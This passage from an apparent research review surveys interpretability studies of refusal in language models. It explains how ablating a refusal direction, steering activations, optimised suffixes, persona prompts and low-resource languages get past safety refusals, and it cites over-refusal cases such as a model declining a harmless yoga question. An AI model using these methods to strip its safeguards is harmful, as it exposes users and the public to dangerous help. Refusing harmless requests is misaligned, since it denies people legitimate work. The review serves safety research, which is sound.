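Averages over many prompts can make models look more alike than they are. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) gave 12 models the same 400 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak prompts. The smallest model's failure rate rose from 11.8% to 70.8%, while the much larger Qwen2.5-72B's rose from 1.8% to 12.6%. These increases differ greatly in percentage points, but the jailbreaks multiplied every model's odds of failure by about 6 to 18.

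Models can have similar average failure rates without failing on the same prompts, so the similarity may or may not come from a common weakness. Qwen2.5-72B failed on about 50 of the 400 jailbreak prompts and DeepSeek-V3 on 48. Their averages would be the same whether Qwen2.5-72B also failed on all of those 48 prompts or on none of them.

Averaging also removes differences that are specific to single prompts. Suppose each template is equally strong on two models, but each model adds its own random effect to every prompt. If these effects vary as much as the templates' strengths do, the two models correlate at 1/(1+1) = 0.5 on single prompts. Averaging over 13 prompts per template, about the number in Chang and colleagues' collection, reduces the variance of the random effects to a thirteenth. The correlation between template averages is then 1/(1+1/13), or about 0.93. If a study reported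 only success rates by attack family, the models would look nearly identical, even though half of the variation on single prompts was specific to each model.

The real models agreed less closely than this. Template rankings correlated at 0.741 in same-recipe pairs, which suggests that pretraining runs also differ in which templates are strong overall. The correlation for whole prompts was slightly higher, at 0.772, partly because some requests are hard for every model to refuse. Subtracting the effects of both template and request lowers the correlation to 0.421, and the prompts look idiosyncratic only after this step.

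The share of prompts that work on every model also depends on how many models are tested, because each additional model is another chance for a prompt to fail. In Chang and colleagues' data, 16.2% of prompts worked at least nine times in ten on both models in a pair of twins, 6.8% did so on all six models from one recipe, and 0.5% did so on all 75 models in a set with one from each pretraining run. Yet about 13% of prompts worked that often on both of any two of those 75 models from different recipes.

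## How refusal is represented inside one model

If different jailbreaks turn off the same internal switch, researchers should be able to find it by looking inside a model. They can't tell from counts of shared failures whether such a common switch is involved. In 2024, one group found something that behaves much like one.

### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded the activations at the end of 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged each group. They then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a vector, which they called the refusal direction. Each layer and token position gives a slightly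 different vector, so they kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate prompts.

As a toy example, suppose each activation x has two numbers, and that x averages (5, 4) for harmful requests and (2, 0) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the model refuses whenever r·x is above 4. A harmful request at (6, 3) has r·x = 6, so the model refuses it. Ablation subtracts 6r, which moves the activation to (2.4, −1.8), where r·x is 0 and the model answers. A harmless request at (2, 1) has r·x = 2, so the model answers it, but adding the full difference moves the activation to (5, 5), where r·x is 7 and the model refuses.

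The real models behaved similarly. They normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from a public collection. With the direction ablated, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers instead. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Ablation had little effect on the models' other abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 on a broad test of knowledge after ablation, compared with 79.9 before. The clearest drop was on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods. The largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on it. Some of its questions concern stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

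Even in these experiments, one direction did not account for all refusals. The Llama 2 models come with a default system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. Without this prompt, the 70B model gave harmful help on 62.9% of requests in a second collection after the direction was removed, compared with 4.4% with the prompt. The two smaller Llama 2 models showed the same pattern, while the Qwen models gave harmful help about as often either way. Something besides this direction must have kept Llama 2 from complying, and Arditi and colleagues found that the wording of the system prompt did not fully explain it. One direction may matter less in more recent models that reason at length before answering. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that removing a single direction left refusal largely intact in the larger Qwen3 models.

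### What control does not establish

The 2024 experiment is strong evidence that the direction helps cause refusal, since removing it reduced refusal and adding it increased refusal in many models. The experiment is weaker evidence about what the direction represents, because harmful and harmless prompts differ in content as well as in whether the model refuses them. Later work separates a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues accept that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger", and describe their result as an existence proof.

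The 13 successes do not show that the models share a direction, because the researchers extracted and tested each direction within a single model. The experiment also does not show whether jailbreaks act on the direction, since ablation edits activations directly and a jailbreak changes only the input text. The researchers found that an optimised suffix suppressed the direction, but they tested only one suffix on one small model.

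Refusal can have more than one component even if a single direction controls it. In a different toy model, the first number tracks danger, the second tracks cruelty, and the model refuses when their sum exceeds 5. The table shows the sum for two requests after each kind of ablation.

| Direction removed | Dangerous request (6, 0) | Cruel request (0, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6, refuses | 6, refuses |
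| Danger | 0, answers | 6, refuses |
| Cruelty | 6, refuses | 0, answers |
| The diagonal between them | 0, answers | 0, answers |

Averaging a mixture of dangerous and cruel requests would give the diagonal. Removing the diagonal stops every refusal in the table, so refusal appears to have one component when it has two. Adding a vector is even less informative, because (6, 0), (0, 6) and (3, 3) each make the model refuse a harmless request at (0, 0), even though the first two are perpendicular.

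### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for further refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They optimised each direction to meet three conditions, rather than computing it from average activations. Adding the direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it had to make the model answer harmful ones while barely changing its answers to harmless ones. The resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as the averaged ones or better, and the drop in TruthfulQA performance was 40% smaller on average. This suggests that the difference between averages captures other information besides refusal.

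The team then searched for whole regions of such directions. Given perpendicular directions b₁ to bₙ, a cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which no weight λ is negative and at least one is positive. In two dimensions this is the quarter of the plane between two axes, and in three it is like the space in the corner of a room. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in which the directions controlled refusal. To test each cone, they drew 256 directions from it at random and ablated them one at a time.

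Control over refusal weakened as the number of dimensions increased, because more of the sampled directions removed refusal poorly. In the Qwen 2.5 family, control weakened faster in the smaller models. Each activation has 5,120 numbers in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model, so the larger model may have more room for distinct directions.

A cone can exist even if the model makes only one decision. The toy model of danger and cruelty applies a single rule to the sum of the two numbers, and it refuses a request at (3, 3) because the sum is 6. Removing either number leaves 3, and removing the diagonal leaves 0. Removing any direction between the axes leaves 3 or less, so the model answers. The cone of directions that control refusal of this request is therefore the whole quarter-plane.

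To look for separate mechanisms, Wollschläger and colleagues needed directions that don't affect each other. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because a model's layers mix their inputs in non-linear ways. When the researchers ablated a direction they had trained to be perpendicular to the averaged one, activations in later layers also extended less far along the averaged direction. Ablating the averaged direction likewise reduced how far activations extended along the trained one.

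They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the other just as strongly expressed at every layer. The measure of expression is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(x, r) = x·r / (‖x‖‖r‖)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

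The search found several directions that nearly met this standard and still controlled refusal, though each new one tended to be weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the averaged direction. Removing several averaged directions from different layers gave no such gain. The researchers also trained suffixes to suppress one of the new directions, and these jailbroke the model 36% of the time, so text alone can influence that direction.

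Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Their results are good evidence of several separate contributions, but these can still be combined into one decision. In the toy model, removing danger doesn't change the cruelty number, yet the model acts only on the sum. The search may also have made the directions more alike than necessary, because it trained them all towards the same target answers, which the team had produced using the averaged direction.

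### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are not harmful, such as a request to transcribe a recording they cannot hear. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concern safety or policy, including hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Four concern requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat the model as a person. They labelled the eleventh over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, but according to their appendix they built it from the unsafe prompts in a test of over-refusal, so it is weak evidence about mistaken refusals.

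The team computed a direction for each category by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on that category's prompts. They report that two of these directions typically have a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. On Gemma, similarities ranged from −0.06, between incomplete requests and over-refusal, to 0.92, between hate speech and crime. The seven safety-related directions, including over-refusal, had an average similarity of 0.71 with one another. The other four averaged 0.64 among themselves, and the average between the two groups was 0.42. Repeating the calculation with new prompts from the same category generally gave a similarity above 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain these differences.

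Intermediate values such as 0.5 are harder to interpret because all the categories except over-refusal used the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two categories and the harmless average are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two difference vectors then meet at 60 degrees at the harmless corner, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. Two categories could therefore have a similarity of 0.5 without sharing a refusal component, so evidence for a shared component has to come from experiments that change the model's behaviour.

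Joad and colleagues steered the models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. With strong steering, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. Results were similar on Llama and Qwen for most directions. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised refusal of harmful prompts to only 65% on Llama and left it at 50% on Qwen.

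Part of this agreement comes from steering so hard that the model refuses almost everything. With gentler steering, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction. Still, the directions seem to differ more in how strongly they act than in the trade-off they produce between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. Five combinations of direction and strength each made the model refuse 98% of harmful prompts and between 65% and 88% of harmless ones.

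The wording of the refusals varied much more. A model steered along the direction for requests beyond its abilities answered a question about robbing an elderly woman by explaining that it had no body. On Gemma, all the refusals produced by two of the directions cited the model's limitations, and 76% of those produced by the incomplete-request direction treated the prompt as unclear. The wording matched the steering direction less closely on Llama and Qwen, where steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced safety language.

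Ablation separated the categories more clearly than steering did. Removing one safety-derived direction from Gemma eliminated its refusals of prompts about crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics. But Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of the prompts in the four non-safety categories, all of which it had refused before the ablation. The paper gives a general range of 30% to 50% for these remaining refusals, but the rate for incomplete requests was only 11% on Llama and 15% on Qwen. The remaining refusals fit the toy model, in which adding either component causes refusal but removing one leaves the other in place.

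A direction made from a single category usually removed few refusals across all categories. On Gemma, the best of the 11 removed only 14%. Directions made from an even mixture of categories removed an average of 46% on Gemma, 38% on Llama and 35% on Qwen. Joad and colleagues report that a direction made from a mixture removed 81%, which they take as evidence of a shared core, but that figure comes from the best of five runs of a recipe that favoured short prompts with clear-cut refusals.

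The choice of examples also mattered. On Gemma, 32 harmful prompts from one safety collection, selected with the collection's own refusal labels, gave a direction that removed 76% of refusals. Another 32 from the same collection gave one that removed 2%. A category's direction may therefore perform poorly because of the prompts used to find it, rather than because the category has its own mechanism.

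### The shared core

The team used a sparse autoencoder to see what the directions had in common. This network rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which for Gemma had 16,384 features per layer. For each category, the researchers ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on harmless prompts the model answered, then kept the top 1,000. In one middle layer, about 1,170 features appeared on at least one of the 11 lists, and 893 of those appeared on all 11. The researchers describe these 893 as a reusable core and the rest as additions specific to certain subjects or styles of refusal.

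The size of the core depends on the cut-off of 1,000. Only a small fraction of the dictionary is active on any one prompt, which means many features near the cut-off may barely distinguish refusals from answers. Steering with just the top ten features for each category gives better evidence. On Gemma, this raised refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts, much as the full directions had. Random features had much weaker effects.

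Some shared features are also hard to interpret. A language model labelled one of them as harmful public communications when given examples from all the data, but as requests for unsupported media when given only prompts beyond the studied model's abilities. The feature may respond to something common to both, or the labels may depend on which examples the labelling model was given.

The results suggest that refusal has many parts but that a single vector can trigger it. A vector that pushes on the shared core makes the model refuse, whichever category it came from, so steering hides the differences between categories. Two jailbreaks could both reduce refusal by weakening different parts of the mechanism, and a defence that restored one part might stop only one of them.

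### Two components about 75 degrees apart

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (November 2026) compared Gemma 2 9B's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals to reveal its own instructions. They fitted one direction to separate harmful prompts from ordinary questions and another to separate questions about the model's instructions from ordinary questions. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.252, an angle of about 75 degrees.

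With only ten prompts per category and 3,584 numbers per activation, many different directions would have separated the groups perfectly. The angle alone is therefore weak evidence, so the researchers relied on interventions. Removing features aligned with the harmful-request direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals to reveal instructions at 100%. Removing features aligned with the second direction cut refusals to reveal instructions from 100% to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%.

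The fall to 35% overstates how much more information Gemma disclosed. A separate judge found that most of the lost refusals had become deflections, in which the model still withheld the information but changed the subject or reframed the question instead of formally declining.

The model's wording could also change while it kept refusing. Khindkar and Povarova added the averaged harmful-request direction to ten questions about the model's instructions. Safety-related expressions, such as "harmful" and "illegal", rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with about 1 to 2 when they added random vectors of the same size. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the time. The reverse experiment had a much weaker effect, so the two components are not symmetric. The change in wording also appeared in Gemma 2 2B, but they did not test other model families.

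### Refusing for lack of knowledge

A model may also decline because it doesn't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these refusals with safety refusals, using 213 sets of four closely matched questions. A set might include requests for a fictional person's phone number, a real person's private number, and two numbers that the model could properly give. Each refused question has its own answerable counterpart, so differences in topic and phrasing affect the results less than in the 11-category comparison.

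The team tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, plus versions of each they had trained to make both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the two refusal directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. If two directions have cosine similarity c, a fraction (1 + c)/2 of each one's squared length lies along the line midway between them. Here, that shared part is 85% to 90%, and the remaining 10% to 15% is specific to each kind of refusal.

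The two kinds of refusal were not interchangeable, however. A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals correctly 80% to 86% of the time, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was correct only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals. The second probe may have learned to detect unfamiliar names, for example, which would do little to help it recognise a privacy violation.

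Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and later specifies the reason. In the final layers, the common direction promoted words such as "sorry", while the difference between the directions separated legal and privacy terms from words about what information is available. Steering along the specific parts also changed the reason a model gave. The order is less certain, because the probes already differed in how well they transferred in early layers. The study also included only question sets on which all six models behaved as intended, so borderline cases might look less orderly.

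### Refusing by mistake

Over-refusals seem to overlap less with safety refusals. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B legitimate tasks with sensitive content, such as translating a violent sentence or classifying its sentiment. They compared the prompts that the model wrongly refused with harmless ones that it answered. In a middle layer, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for correct refusals. Joad and colleagues found a similarity of only about 0.1 for wrongly refused prompts in Gemma.

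The direction for over-refusal also differed by task, so no single vector described it well. Activations for a wrongly refused translation were close to those for translations the model completed and far from those for harmful requests. The main data included only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis, but the researchers also found separate directions when they extended the test to 12 tasks.

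Removing the general refusal direction still reduced over-refusals from 55% to 25%, as we would expect if mistaken and correct refusals share some mechanisms. But it reduced correct refusals more, from 65% to 20%. Maskey and colleagues then tried adjusting the activations separately for each task. This eliminated the over-refusals in their sample, but correct refusals still fell from 65% to 30%.

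## Whether languages, model families and architectures share a refusal representation

Arditi and colleagues used English prompts and tested each refusal direction only in the model it came from. Later researchers tried such directions in other languages and, with more difficulty, in other models.

### One refusal direction for many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages. They sent three models 572 harmful requests in each language, and a classifier judged English translations of the exchanges. The models complied with 0.4% to 9.6% of requests in English, 57% to 83% in Yoruba (a West African language), and fewer than 30% in every other language.

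The researchers then computed a refusal direction from English prompts and removed it while models from four families answered requests in all 14 languages. Compliance rose in every language. They also computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts and tested them on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Removing any one of these directions raised compliance to about 90% or more in the languages where the models normally refused.

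Within each model, the refusal directions from different languages were roughly parallel, but the models often separated harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in other languages than in English. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why translating a harmful request can get it past a model's refusal. They argue that a model has a single refusal mechanism for all languages, but that a harmful request in a poorly covered language may not trigger it.

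### Languages that safety training barely reaches

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little text and software available for training. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 14B in three more languages, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

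The English and Belarusian directions transferred well. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian to 99%, and removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English to 93%. The table gives the percentage of requests the model complied with when Ivanova removed the other two directions.

| Language of the requests | Unmodified model | Bashkir direction removed | Tajik direction removed |
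|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 6 | 33 |
| Belarusian | 25 | 44 | 72 |
| Bashkir | 88 | 72 | 89 |
| Tajik | 92 | 85 | 92 |

Compliance in Bashkir and Tajik was already so high that it had little room to rise. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining gap each direction closed:

(compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

The Tajik direction scored 0.00 on Tajik and 0.06 on Bashkir. The Bashkir direction scored below zero on both, because the model refused more often without it. But the Tajik direction closed about 63% of the gap for Belarusian and 30% for English, so it seems to contain some of the refusal direction mixed with a lot of noise. Ivanova's conclusion that neither direction reliably controls refusal in any language is therefore too strong for the Tajik direction.

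We'd expect this from a direction computed as a difference between averages. If the model refuses hardly any harmful requests in Bashkir, the difference contains little information about refusal.

The English refusal direction still affected both Bashkir and Tajik. Removing it eliminated more than half of the few remaining refusals, and adding it cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. So the model can refuse in these languages through the same mechanism, but harmful requests rarely activate it. Safety training seems to work in a language only to the extent that the model can already recognise harm in it, which is a case of mismatched generalisation.

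These results come from one model, and any answer that isn't a refusal counts as compliance. Some of the 92% compliance in Tajik may be poor answers from a model with very little ability in the language.

### Carrying a direction into another architecture

All of this concerns languages within a single model. To test whether two models share a refusal representation, researchers have to translate between their internal coordinates. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tried this with models that process text in very different ways.

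Most language models are transformers, which use attention to look back at earlier tokens directly. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text and updates it with each token. RWKV-6 is a recurrent model that also carries information forward but updates it differently, and Zamba2 combines attention and state-space layers. If refusal depended on attention, a refusal direction from a transformer should not represent refusal in Falcon-Mamba.

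The researchers gave two models the same harmful and harmless prompts and fitted a map from one model's activations to the other's. The simplest choice is a flexible linear map, but it can make unrelated directions look alike because it can stretch, shrink and merge them. For example, a map that sends (a, b) to (a + b, 0) puts both (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the horizontal axis. If that axis is the second model's refusal direction, any direction from the first model that doesn't map to zero will look like a refusal direction. In the real models, random directions had cosine similarities of up to 0.515 with the second model's refusal direction after mapping.

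A rotation is more constrained, because it preserves every length and angle. However it turns (1, 0) and (0, 1), they stay perpendicular. If X and Y hold the two models' activations for the same prompts, the method finds the matrix R that minimises

‖RX − Y‖, subject to RᵀR = I

where I is the identity matrix. (This also allows mirror images.) A close fit means that the two models already arranged the prompts in similar patterns.

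Bosco and Srinivasan trained a probe to recognise harmful prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, rotated it into Falcon-Mamba's coordinates and got an AUROC of 1.00 on new prompts. As a control, they fitted the rotation to mismatched pairs, in which the two models' activations came from different prompts, and the probe failed to transfer (AUROC 0.33).

They also fitted the rotation and the probes on seven categories of harm and tested them on the eighth, holding out each category in turn. Probes from Llama and Mistral 7B did about as well in Falcon-Mamba as its own probe, with averages of 0.95. On the hardest category, discrimination, Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78 and a transported probe scored 0.75.

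### What happened when they removed the transported direction

To test whether the direction causes refusal, the researchers also rotated a transformer's refusal direction into each of the other models and ablated it there. The control was a random direction, rotated the same way and then made perpendicular to the receiving model's own refusal direction. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered with harmful help.

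| Model and part edited | Source of direction | Unmodified | Transported direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5 | 44.0 | 9.0 |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5 | 45.0 | 9.5 |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0 | 54.7 | 32.3 |
| Zamba2, state-space layers | Llama | 8.9 | 93.3 | 22.8 |
| Zamba2, attention layers | Llama | 8.9 | 16.7 | 8.9 |

Removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction gave 41.5%, close to the result for the transported directions. The evidence is weaker for RWKV-6, where removing a random direction eliminated nearly a third of refusals, and for Zamba2's attention layers, where the effect was too small to be decisive.

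The rotation gave no usable result in reverse, from Falcon-Mamba into a transformer. Mistral appeared to give harmful help on 92.5% of requests, but only 3.0% of its answers were coherent, so Bosco and Srinivasan do not count this as evidence. The flexible map did work in reverse, and removing Falcon-Mamba's refusal direction from Llama with it raised the success rate from 2.5% to 79.0%.

The rotation test is less strict than it sounds, because a rotation can turn any single direction to point along any other, even though it preserves the angles between directions. The researchers fitted the rotation to a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, and the difference between the two is probably one of the largest that both models represent. The best-fitting rotation will therefore tend to line up the two refusal directions, even if the models have little else in common.

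In Falcon-Mamba, the transported direction had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the model's own. Removing one was practically the same as removing the other, so the similar success rates add little evidence of a shared representation. The control with mismatched prompts is also inconclusive, because random re-pairing matches many harmful prompts with harmless ones and destroys even a crude separation between the two groups.

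The rotation also worked only after the researchers rescaled every coordinate. Without this step, the transported directions had cosine similarities of 0.68 (from Llama) and 0.35 (from Mistral) with Falcon-Mamba's own direction, and removing them had little effect. The models' activations therefore match only after both a rotation and a rescaling, which is a looser relationship than a rotation alone.

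The held-out categories are better evidence, since a good score there requires the models' representations to match on kinds of harm that were not used in the fitting. A comparison using only a few labelled prompts for Falcon-Mamba supports this. The researchers used these prompts either to compute a direction from scratch or to fit a map that transported a direction from Llama, which had plenty of labelled prompts. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the transported direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts from an unseen category, compared with 62.8% for the direction computed from scratch.

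The architectures differed in where researchers could find a usable direction. Each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. Directions computed from the layers' separate outputs strengthened refusal in all four kinds of model. Directions computed from the running total mostly had no effect or produced garbled text, unless they were applied within a narrow range of strengths.

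### Maps fitted without any refusal data

A map fitted only to ordinary prompts would avoid aligning harmful and harmless groups in advance. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) fitted such maps between seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using about 1,000 general instructions. Its method, MATCHA, reconstructs each layer of one model from a weighted mixture of the other's layers.

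To transfer refusal steering between models, the researchers translated the target model's activations into the source model's coordinates, changed them along the source model's refusal direction, and translated that change back. Neither translation map had been fitted to examples of refusal. The table gives success rates on one set of 387 harmful requests for seven models, each steered with directions from the other six.

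| Steered model | Average success (%) | Range across the six directions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73 | 34–91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67 | 37–84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 8–80 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50 | 34–66 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 37 | 6–51 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18 | 2–30 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 4–26 |

Directions transferred 43% of the time on average across all 42 pairings. The rate was 81% between Llama models but only 26% between Qwen models, which was lower than the 39% rate between families. The best result came from steering the smallest Llama with a direction from Qwen 2.5 7B.

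Within the Llama and Qwen families, transfer was also less effective when the steered model was larger. The Platonic representation hypothesis might lead us to expect the opposite, although larger models may be harder to steer by any method.

A low success rate doesn't prove that two models represent refusal differently, because the map between them may be poor. When Sudakov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with a direction from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the mapping method MATCHA succeeded on 8% of requests, while a simpler map that used only the last layers of the Llama model succeeded on 97%. MATCHA had the highest average success of the alignment methods in the main comparison, but it was the best method for only 10 to 12 of the 42 pairings, depending on the set of requests.

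High success rates are also ambiguous. The researchers tried both adding and subtracting each direction and kept whichever setting worked best on separate prompts. In six of the 42 pairings, MATCHA's best setting added the refusal direction, which should have made the model refuse more. Three of those pairings still had success rates between 34% and 40%. The map may have reversed the direction, or adding a large enough vector may disrupt refusal regardless of what the vector represents. Testing random directions of the same size would help distinguish these possibilities.

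A rotation fitted only to ordinary prompts would be a stronger test than either of the two cross-model studies. Bosco and Srinivasan used a constrained map but fitted it to harmful and harmless prompts. Sudakov and colleagues used ordinary prompts, but their map was flexible.

### Why separately built models might converge

Models might represent refusal similarly because their developers pretrained them on much the same text, gave them similar safety examples or trained them on other models' answers. The task itself may also explain the similarity, because any model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones must have activations that differ between the two groups, and subtracting one group's average activations from the other's will pick up that difference.

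A transformer's refusal direction also worked in Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention layers. This is evidence against attention as the source of the resemblance. The experiments also help to distinguish recognising harm from refusing. Bosco and Srinivasan could detect harmful prompts in five Mamba models that had only been pretrained, with AUROCs from 0.89 to 0.99, so models don't need safety data to represent harm.

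Refusal seems to need safety training. Codestral-Mamba is a programming model with little of it. A probe separated harmful from harmless prompts in the model perfectly, but strengthening the supposed refusal direction made its text break down before it ever refused. Pretraining apparently gives a model some representation of harm, and safety training then connects that representation to refusal. This would also explain the language results, because a connection learned mainly in English would work in any language where the model represents harm in much the same way.

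It is harder to tell whether the resemblance comes from similar pretraining text or from the task. All these models learned to predict human writing, much of which distinguishes harmful acts from harmless ones. Researchers could test this by comparing the refusal directions of models pretrained on very different text but given the same safety training. Chang and colleagues built similar models, but compared only which prompts worked on them.

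The cross-model experiments compare finished models that differ in many ways at once, so none of them isolates the effect of safety data or of copying. Chang and colleagues found that changing the safety data greatly altered which prompts worked, so similar safety data could plausibly make refusal more alike. Angell and colleagues found that training a student on another model's harmless answers, a form of copying, made the two models' representations more similar. Neither result shows how much of the resemblance between existing models came from safety data or copying.

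A cleaner experiment would be to train two copies of one base model on unrelated sets of safety examples and compare the copies' refusal directions. If the directions still matched, the safety data could not be the main reason they match.

### One attack can affect similar models differently

Even if two models represent refusal in the same way, an attack may affect that representation differently in each. The image attacks that failed to transfer between systems with the same language model are some evidence of this.

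Bosco and Srinivasan found another difference between architectures in persona attacks. They measured how wrapping a harmful request in a persona prompt shifted each model's activations, then compared that shift with the refusal direction. The cosine similarity was −0.30 in Falcon-Mamba and −0.49 in RWKV-6, but 0.65 in Llama and 0.74 in Mistral, which are transformers. Part of this gap comes from where they took the measurements. The transformer figures are from the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, and the similarity was close to zero at the output of the attention layers.

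The models also responded differently to strengthening refusal. It cut the persona attack's success on Falcon-Mamba from 81.5% to 30.0% but raised it on Mistral from 63.5% to 78.0%, even though Mistral's refusal direction had matched Falcon-Mamba's almost perfectly after rotation. Strengthening refusal while suppressing the persona's effect reduced success on Falcon-Mamba further, to 17.5%. In a separate test, the same combination cut success on Mistral only from 86.0% to 51.0%, and it did not carry over to RWKV-6 or Zamba2.

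## Whether different jailbreaks disable refusal in the same way

Bosco and Srinivasan found that persona attacks move activations in different ways in different models. Very different attacks may also change one model's activations in the same way. Two studies from 2024 tested this, and their results nearly contradict each other.

### One vector that stops many attacks

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) collected 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. They studied four open chat models: Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. In a middle layer of each model, they recorded the activation at the end of every request, with and without the jailbreak. For each type that worked well, they averaged the differences between the two activations and called the result a jailbreak vector.

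They then took 20 successful prompts of each type and subtracted one vector at a time while the model answered. If each type had its own mechanism, subtracting its vector should have stopped only that type. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still worked, averaged over all types, for some of the vectors.

| Source of the vector | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
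| Rules about writing style | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| A persona | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Optimised suffixes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Encyclopedia format | 13.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Random numbers | 66.2 | 56.5 | 61.3 | 71.4 |

Every jailbreak vector stopped at least 86% of the attacks, most of which were other types of jailbreak. The vector from optimised suffixes stopped every attack on three models, although those suffixes are meaningless and differ from one request to the next. Random vectors of the same length stopped only 29% to 43%, sometimes by garbling the answer rather than making the model refuse.

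The vectors also worked in reverse. With them added to the activations for plain harmful requests, the models complied 27% to 93% of the time, compared with at most 19% for a random vector.

Ball and colleagues conclude that the attacks have a common component. But each attack's vector is the difference between prompts that the model mostly answers and prompts that it mostly refuses, so it will contain the change from refusing to answering, however the attack caused that change. Subtracting the vector may therefore restore refusal much as adding a refusal direction does, even if the attacks disabled refusal in different ways.

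The similarity between the vectors adds little evidence that the jailbreaks disable refusal in the same way. Most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, but the researchers subtracted the activations of the same plain requests to make every vector for a model. That shared subtraction alone can produce a similarity of about 0.5, as with the refusal categories that Joad and colleagues compared.

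The subtraction test used only harmful requests, so a vector that made the model refuse everything would have scored perfectly. Its 25 jailbreak types also did not include requests encoded in Base64 or a letter-substitution cipher, which are among the clearest examples of mismatched generalisation.

### Probes that miss unfamiliar attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for a shared sign that jailbreak attacks are about to succeed. Their 10,800 prompts were 300 unmodified harmful requests and the versions produced by applying each of 35 attack methods to them.

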